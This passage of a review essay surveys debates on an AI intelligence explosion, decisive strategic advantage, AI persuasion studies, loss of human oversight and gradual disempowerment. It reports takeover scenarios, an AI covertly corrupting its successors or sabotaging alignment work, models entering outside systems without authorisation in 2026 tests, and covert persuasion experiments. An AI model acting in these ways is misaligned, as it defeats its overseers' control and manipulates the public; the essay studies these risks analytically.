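In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires progress in both capability and efficiency. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks, σ is 0.61, and AI labour amounts to 100 times the human workforce. Research output is then about 68 times what people would produce alone. Ten times as much AI labour raises it to about 207 times, and another tenfold increase raises it to only about 315 times, because the tasks that still need people limit output. If AI labour instead stays at 100 times the human workforce, automating the remaining tasks can never raise output above 101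 times, because the total supply of labour is only 101 times the human workforce.

Tadepalli tests whether AI is improving fast enough in each respect by comparing the rate of improvement with the growth of research effort. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Efficiency has therefore doubled about 1.07 times for each doubling of effort, just above the threshold.

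Capability returns take more steps to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can handle, and attributes 46% of the growth in that length to better software and the rest to compute. The timings of 96 METR tasks suggest that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Together with σ, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, meaning that each doubling of research effort raises the limit set by human tasks about elevenfold.

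Both numbers exceed 1, so on these central estimates an explosion would occur. But the uncertainty is very wide. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range based on published evidence:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
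| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% is the share of assumed inputs that lead to an explosion, not, as Tadepalli points out, the probability of one, and different assumptions would change it. The simulations show fairly clearly that the most useful input to know is the rate of efficiency progress. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

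The capability condition may be less secure than the estimate of 3.45 suggests. In the model, if task lengths double every 131 days, the share of work that needs people should fall by about two thirds in five months. At Anthropic it fell by only a quarter between March and August, from 99% to 74%. With that slower rate and the other inputs unchanged, capability returns are slightly less than 1. Two figures from one company are not enough to overturn the estimate, and automation may speed up later, because Tadepalli's steady rate applies only once AI can handle tasks above a certain length.

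The model's omissions could also change the answer. It leaves out compute for experiments, and it does not account for AI choosing research directions better than any person could, which could make an explosion more likely. Tadepalli also had to combine growth rates from different periods, such as staff numbers since late 2022 and running costs since April 2024.

### The sceptics' case

Most tests of AI research measure how well an agent can improve a score, but much research begins without one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research of this second kind. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers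 who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, except with a bug in the surrounding software. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the project's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents failed because of poor judgement.

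One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. The other looked inside a model for signals that its data had changed in character. It tried a few without success and concluded that none existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. Across about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. A laboratory that used agents like these for all its research would run many experiments well but on poorly chosen questions, and adding more copies of the agents would not obviously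 help.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with other technologies. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains on AI measures bring sharply diminishing benefits, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

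The point about resources is the strongest, and Tadepalli's figures support it. If laboratories needed 2.4 times as many researchers each year to sustain past progress, AI would have to supply equivalent growth every year just to keep progress from slowing once hiring stopped. A company could therefore automate a great deal of research and see no acceleration. The large productivity gains reported for AI would be real, but much of them would go toward offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

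### Replies to the sceptics

The main objection to the study by Kirgis and colleagues is that it covered only two papers and used a model that Anthropic has since surpassed. When they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared, so the choice of software doesn't explain them. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The failures are compatible with the evidence that AI systems sometimes judge next steps better than experts do, because an agent may be good at picking the next experiment for a well-defined question but bad at recognising that its whole approach has failed.

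The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach to the question. This probably matters little, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research of this kind and how much on improving a known score. If most of the gains come from improving known scores, agents could speed up development considerably without writing an acceptable conference paper.

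Their results also suggest a possible remedy. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, laboratories could use them to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

Another common objection is that AI doesn't transform most people's jobs. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, largely agrees. He thinks it naive to assume that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work, because the models lack basic learning abilities. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect AI research to be easier to automate than most work because it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's.

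Naam argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's November report weakens that argument, because it found acceleration at one leading company and no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. The report does not address his estimate of how strong the feedback loop would be without growth in staff or compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues agree with Naam that the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. They cite the same economic model, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

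The remaining disagreement is largely about how fast the gap is closing. Naam's gap of five to ten times applies to the systems of September 2026, and AI's share of unsupervised research at Anthropic had risen from 1% to 26% in the five months before. If that share keeps rising quickly, the loop will get stronger, but it may stall well before the threshold if the remaining work mostly requires the judgement that Kirgis's agents lacked.

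The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, thinks that discussions of AI safety concentrate too much on a sudden takeoff (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). In introducing Naam's essay, he expected AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an intelligence explosion. This is a fair point about the eventual level of AI, but the strength of the feedback loop still affects how much time people have to prepare.

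### The data that would decide it

The most valuable missing figure is how quickly frontier laboratories are reducing the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of ability. Tadepalli had to estimate this mainly from the prices of a few open models. The laboratories could measure it directly for their own models, along with the research effort behind each improvement. If efficiency has been doubling much more slowly than effort, no explosion occurs in Tadepalli's model, however many tasks AI learns to do.

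Companies would also have to disclose how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers, which Chan, Winter and colleagues consider necessary for estimating r properly. Anthropic's 378 task categories, with a rating for each, would show whether the work left to people is shrinking evenly or consists of a few tasks that AI has barely begun to do.

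Disclosing this sort of evidence might not be enough to settle the question. METR saw much of it at Anthropic, and thought that much of what the company later redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. It is also hard to separate the effects of labour and compute in past records, because both were growing at the same time.

A laboratory could separate the effects of AI labour and compute by experiment. It could give some research teams ten times as much AI labour with the same compute for experiments, and others ten times the compute with the same labour. It could then compare how much each group improves the efficiency of its models over six months. If the extra labour achieved almost nothing without extra compute, a software intelligence explosion would be very unlikely, even with AI doing all the research. If it achieved nearly as much as the extra compute did, the objection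 that limited compute would hold back progress would be much weaker, and the outcome would depend mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

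## Whether a lead in intelligence becomes a lead in power

Suppose that the feedback loop does turn out to be strong enough for an explosion. Several companies would be taking part, and one of them would be slightly ahead when it began. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that even a slight lead might settle who runs the world afterwards. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the argument, which has four steps:

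- Projects competing to develop a technology are typically a few months to a few years apart.
- If takeoff is fast, the leader can go from human level to superintelligence within that gap.
- This puts the leader so far ahead that it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could dominate the world if it chose to.
- It can use the advantage to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

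The second step can hold even if the rival is also advancing. If progress keeps accelerating, a rival whose takeoff starts slightly later may still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom supports the fourth step by pointing out that the holder could use its technology to stop others from catching up, especially in the fields its security depends on. A singleton with good enough surveillance might then last forever. It could end arms races, but if it turned out badly, there would be no other country to overtake it or take in its emigrants.

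Bostrom thinks a singleton of some kind will more likely than not form eventually. This claim is weaker than the claim that an AI project will seize that position, because he bases it partly on the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions. Grace says people often reject the stronger claim because they doubt that one project could become more capable than the rest of the world in under a month. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the leading project would be.

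### What a three-month lead is worth

If progress ran ten times faster, a rival three months behind the leader would trail by about 30 months of progress at today's pace. Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a three-month lead makes the leader's software 26% more efficient than the rival's. Thirty months of progress would make it about ten times as efficient, so the leader could run about ten times as many AI researchers on the same number of chips.

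Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a lead could be decisive even in a slow takeoff, which he defined as a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that a 30-year lead in technology would probably have been enough to take over the world at any time since the Industrial Revolution. At that faster pace, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and he considered leads of that size fairly common.

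Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If the projects keep all their discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the projects' progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the second car covers it in much less time because both are going much faster.

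The effect can be roughly calculated by assuming, as Kokotajlo does, that a project's progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Take two projects of equal size that start three months apart, and let the pace of progress rise tenfold. If a share s of each project's progress comes from its own secret research, the lead in ideas grows by a factor of 10^s:

| Share of progress from secret research | Lead, in months of progress at today's pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
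|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 days |
| 10% | 3.8 | 11 days |
| 30% | 6 | 18 days |
| 50% | 9.5 | 29 days |
| All | 30 | 3 months |

The figure of 30 months is therefore an upper limit for equally matched projects, reached only if they share nothing. Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage is unlikely to the extent that many projects contribute to progress. He still expects that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company to gain one. The table is consistent with this, because a company that did far more research than any rival would pull away faster than these equally matched projects do.

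Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on secrets, but the share may be rising. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that companies use their most advanced systems internally first, and that they could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. If a company's own AI systems made most of its discoveries and it published few of them, it would be close to the bottom row.

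### Whether one project can outgrow the world

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this question in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that one project might find a few deep insights, build a system able to improve itself, and overtake everyone else. One of his precedents was human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain, which other species could not copy, let one species take over the planet. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, which people in different places would trade and copy, so that the world would advance more or less together. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but the first farmers and the first factory owners did not come to rule everyone else.

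According to Grace, Hanson thought the debate was about whether there were still "architectural" innovations to be made, meaning changes in overall design with very large effects. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher and wrote, "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". Later AI history partly supports both men. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did make a huge difference. But Google researchers published it in 2017 and OpenAI soon built on it, so the benefit spread much as Hanson would have predicted. A company that made a comparable discovery today might well keep it secret.

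Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the case for continuous progress in a contribution to Grace's guide. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or wartime alliance. A small group with better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the group's size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. Even that would give it the equivalent of $10 trillion, a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

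The budget in this example is out of date. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are investing more, as a fraction of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A project with $100 billion would reach the same $10 trillion with a 100-fold increase. But its rivals would also be using AI, so its advantage would depend on how much more productive it became than they did.

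One reader objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could defeat the world's armies or steal from it. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, so governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it get away with theft. He accepted that a sudden change in what is valuable could produce a decisive advantage. If AI research abruptly became the most important resource, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90%. He thought this fairly unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

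Continuous progress can also be fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly lower than the one before. Tom Davidson, whose model Alexander was discussing, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. If AI's share of jobs rose steadily over those three years, a rival three months behind would trail by about seven percentage points. That gap doesn't look decisive, though the same three months could matter much more in the following year.

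Theft spreads capability too. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but didn't test its own bomb until four years after the first American test, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's files has the whole model at once but still needs chips to run it. With a tenth as many chips as the victim, the thief could run only a tenth as many copies. Military systems may spread more slowly than commercial ones. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that if armed forces find it hard to adapt commercial AI, existing powers such as the United States and China will gain more from moving first.

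Selling AI also spreads its power. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without having a decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies. Control of a new technology is usually divided like this. She suggests that an inventor of writing would have been unwise to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power alone.

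Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree less than this debate suggests. Christiano agrees that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and doubts only that a company could. Kokotajlo has in mind a company that is taken over by its own AI systems and then uses AI to take control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, not through war. How well the government could resist would then matter more than how much research the company does compared with the rest of the world.

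### How rivals might respond

Rivals that are falling behind can try to stop the leader as well as catch up. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner asserts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival depends on the race. A government that believed this and expected to come second would have good reason to act before the race was over. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander suggests that if the United States were on track to get superintelligence three months before China, China might consider physical attacks on American data centres.

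In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this threat as a deterrent. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that sabotage is easy enough that the superpowers already deter each other in this way. They would combine deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening each state's economy and armed forces.

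If the threat is credible, no state has a decisive strategic advantage, since its rivals can still stop it. But MAIM is harder to operate than nuclear deterrence. A state can hardly miss a nuclear attack, and it only needs to be able to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, it has to notice a rival's progress in time to interrupt it. A software intelligence explosion requires no new buildings for satellites to photograph. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a rival that went unnoticed for two months would make what is now 20 months' worth of progress. Poor information could also lead a state to attack a project that posed no threat.

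Others conclude that states shouldn't race at all. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race also make racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would be militarily decisive and states care above all about survival, a race makes war between great powers more likely. It also raises the risks that people lose control of the AI and that liberal democracy suffers. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that neither raced but will race if it doubts the other's restraint. Each would therefore benefit from being able to check what the other was doing. Kokotajlo now advocates something similar. In *AI 2040*, a plan he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, he and his co-authors imagine the United States and China avoiding a race by being extremely open with each other about AI research.

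Security scholars disagree about whether there would be a single winner. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more groups. In the second case, many groups might be able to do terrible damage without being able to dominate the others.

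### What intelligence can do by itself

An AGI has to affect the world outside the data centre to turn a lead in intelligence into power. Persuasion is an obvious way to start because it requires only words. Two large studies tested it in 2026.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

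| Persuader | Average shift towards the position, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after being coached with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.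 Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years.

Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, which people who want to use AI for political persuasion can't usually count on.

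Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's political views during ordinary use. They gave a chatbot they had built to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida or South Dakota. After four weeks, some participants got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point in the intended direction, which was too little to distinguish from zero, though there was a small effect on a broader measure of opinion. By comparison, a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved support by 21 points.

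The secret arguments rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The mentions were also brief, and participants who saw more of them were no more persuaded. Participants still rated the chatbot as more biased than other participants rated the ordinary version, and they were less willing to keep using it.

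The comparison with the open argument is not quite fair. The researchers measured the open argument's effect as soon as it ended, while many of the secret mentions came days or weeks before the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up shows how much difference a delay can make. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last day, the secret version's effect on the broader measure was about three times the average, but still less than a third of the open argument's. Velez and colleagues also told their chatbot to be restrained, and didn't train it specifically to persuade.

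Together the studies suggest that AI is very persuasive when people choose to listen, and that quietly changing the opinions of a whole population is difficult. Neither study tested influence over a few important people, which may matter most for seizing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers as one way that someone with secret access to frontier AI could threaten institutions. Officials who consulted an AI all day would give it far more opportunities to persuade them than the participants gave Velez and colleagues' chatbot. But most officials have colleagues, political opponents and other advisers to contradict what it tells them.

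Readers of Grace's guide discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a few hundred people with superior technology defeating millions. Some objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

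Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology by much, because experiments take time and specialised materials need supply chains. Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on producing enriched uranium and plutonium, and better physicists could have saved only some of it. An AI that designed a new weapon would likewise need factories and people willing to run them, at least until it controlled enough robots. Some kinds of harm depend less on factories and workers than the defences against them do. An engineered virus would spread by itself, but people would have to make each dose of a vaccine and give it to a patient.

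More intelligence is also of limited use in predicting systems where small errors grow quickly. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error about a thousandfold. Wars and financial markets may be at least as hard to predict, since the people involved react to what they expect others to do. An AI could plan for many possible outcomes and respond faster than its opponents, but it couldn't rely on a long plan going as intended.

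These limits matter least in computer networks, where AI can act without waiting for someone to carry out its plans. During tests in 2026, for example, AI models entered outside computer systems without authorisation. Chan, Winter and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They note that defenders can use AI too, and could keep pace with attackers.

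### Whether the AI or its owners would hold the power

People, rather than AI itself, could hold a decisive advantage gained through AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat a takeover by AI and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as separate dangers. They reject the common view that everything depends on making AI share human goals. A superintelligence that faithfully followed its instructions could make a small group more powerful than any government in history.

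Bostrom distinguishes the size of the group that builds an AI from the size of the group that controls it. The controlling group could be as small as the invented laboratory's five-person board, and it would need less cooperation from soldiers and officials than past rulers did. Power might also go to the companies that supply AI rather than to its users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a political campaign had equally persuasive AI, the developer could influence the result by deciding which positions the AI would argue for.

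Whether the AI itself would hold the power depends partly on its goals. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a system might seek them without wanting power for its own sake. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this could happen without hostility or consciousness. But they stress that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power or resist people who try to stop it. A system that reliably wanted to do what its operators asked would leave the power with them, however intelligent it was.

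Nobody can yet reliably confirm what an advanced system's goals are, so human oversight matters as well. Suppose that a company's AI has a decisive lead in cyberwarfare and that its goals differ from the company's. If staff can understand what the AI is doing and stop it, they can discover the problem and retrain it, so the company loses time but keeps control. If they can't, the company will seem to hold the advantage until its orders conflict with the AI's goals. Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who have control in name but can't exercise it have lost it.

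Automating AI research could make oversight harder when it matters most, because fewer people would be doing the research and fewer would know enough to notice that something was wrong. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals might also secretly corrupt the development of its successors, so that each generation inherited the problem.

A leader can use its lead to be careful. If its nearest rival is three months behind, the leader can pause for two months to examine its systems and still be first. But if progress is ten times faster and 90% of it is shared, that rival is only 11 days behind, and a two-month pause would give up first place. The conditions that make it hard to gain a decisive advantage could therefore also make it hard to check whether the AI is safe, unless the leading projects agree to slow down together.

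## Whether AI gradually takes over work and decisions

AI could come to run most of the world's affairs without anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Companies and governments would hand over one job after another because AI did each better or more cheaply. AI's share of the work would rise first, and final authority would gradually follow, until people had little say in what happened. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if AI improved steadily and no system ever sought power.

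### How people could lose influence

Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because none of them can run without people. The second reason is easy to miss because there has never been an economy without workers or a state without officials.

| System | How people steer it on purpose | Why it has needed people anyway |
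|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, choosing what to buy and where to work | People do the work, and their wages pay for most of what it produces |
| State | Elections, protests, public consultations | People pay the taxes and staff the army, police and civil service |
| Culture | Education, criticism, moderation | Ideas survive only if people hold them and pass them on |

If AI took over the roles in the last column, the deliberate methods would weaken too, since a strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer who can immediately replace the strikers.

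Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people can buy coffee because they earn wages, and growers supply it because people can pay. If AI did the work, the money now paid to workers would by default go elsewhere. Competition would push firms to hand over work and decisions, because a company that waited for human approval of every investment could lose business to one that let AI decide immediately. Expecting automation could also help bring it about, because students and employers have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon make worthless. Fewer people then end up able to do the work, which strengthens the case for using AI.

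In the milder outcome, people stay rich through investments or government payments while they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, so citizens tend to have less influence over them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might be in a similar position. It might also need fewer soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Politicians could keep winning elections and signing laws while AI systems drafted the laws, advised on them and carried them out.

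The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems wrote and passed to each other would not have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data for later models, and people found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

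The three systems may not keep one another in check. For example, governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising to protect it.

### Whether everyone would lose out

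Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff speeds, replied in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that losing wages is different from losing all income. People would still own companies, land and shares, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, competition might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since anyone could copy them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson agrees that wealth would become much more concentrated, but he doesn't agree that people as a whole would lose it.

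Davidson argues similarly about politics, where a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their users intended, the systems would truthfully warn these people that they were losing control, and the group would be small enough to agree on a response. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

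Defenders of the argument answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People who live entirely on investments can't fall back on wages if they lose them, as workers can. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it. This example also partly supports Davidson, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him.

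The scenario also needs AI that is misaligned enough to let people down, but not enough to seize power. Davidson doubts that this would last, because people would have millions of fast AI researchers work on fixing the misalignment. These AIs would either succeed or sabotage the work, and sabotage would be a more familiar kind of AI takeover.

Even so, he found the best case he could build for gradual disempowerment more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about 20 frontier companies in several rival blocs compete to sell AI that pursues its own aims some of the time. Customers who accept this do better in business than those who don't, so each person gains on their neighbours while humanity's total share shrinks. These customers come to believe that the AI's aims have value, prefer products that don't warn them otherwise, and take other people's warnings as insults.

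Davidson's objections leave a good case that most people could gradually lose influence, but a much weaker one that the owners of AI would lose it too. If the owners kept control, AI would do nearly all the work but would not have final authority.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback loops that make things worse and leave out serious resistance. He notes that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the withdrawals that make it fail. Similarly, the belief that a technological singularity is coming could cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrived. This is a good reason not to treat smooth decline as a forecast, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A country that kept AI out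 of its government might worry about falling behind countries that used it.

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Relying on AI is not enough by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, similarly treats deferring to an AI as disempowering if, for example, it distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. Following good medical advice does not disempower a patient. The study also warns that teams of people and AI could produce work that departs from what people alone would have valued, and still win business because they were more efficient.

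### What an economic singularity would be

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on how fast the economy grows, but the idea of an economic singularity does. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) describes it as a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which economic growth accelerates sharply.

Economic growth has accelerated sharply before. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and about a hundred times as fast as in the period before. In the industrial period, output has doubled about every 15 years. If a new period were a hundred times faster, output would double about every 55 days and rise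 roughly a hundredfold in a year.

The pattern also gives a rough date. Growth of a few hundredfold takes eight or nine doublings, or 120 to 135 years at the industrial pace. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) estimated that the industrial period had already lasted about a century. He thought a faster period might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. The data cannot narrow that range much, because they cover only two transitions and rely on population estimates for output in the earliest periods. Hanson says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new period. Growth in that period would be exponential, as in earlier ones, so it would not have a vertical asymptote.

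Nordhaus looked for warning signs in economic statistics. In his model, the most important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can take the place of other inputs such as labour. Above 1, cheap capital replaces labour so readily that a fixed workforce doesn't hold back output. Below 1, labour becomes the scarce ingredient and takes a growing share of income. The difference is large even in a simplified economy where capital and labour start with half of income each and the workforce then stays fixed:

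| Effective capital | Output if elasticity is 1.25 | Capital's share | Output if elasticity is 0.8 | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 times the start | 96 | 80% | 8.3 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 times | 42,000 | 94% | 14 | 3% |

Nordhaus used 1.25 in one of his simulations. According to Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, technology in that simulation makes capital 10% more productive every year, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

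If a singularity of this kind is approaching, the national accounts should therefore show productivity growth speeding up and capital's share of income rising towards 100%. Nordhaus derived six such predictions, and the data contradicted four of them. For instance, productivity growth was slowing. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the tests, he concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

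The tests can detect a singularity that builds up over decades across the whole economy. They are less useful for detecting a speedup in AI research that starts inside a few companies, because those companies could make enormous progress before national statistics changed much. Nordhaus published the first version of the tests in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT appeared, so those results are weak evidence about the 2030s and the tests are worth repeating.

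### The slowest tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones explain why even excellent AI might not transform the economy. They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries that become much more productive, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheap, and spending shifts to services that improve slowly. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, the tasks left to people hold back the whole economy, much as they hold back research in Tadepalli's. Growth can still become explosive if AI does every task in producing both goods and ideas.

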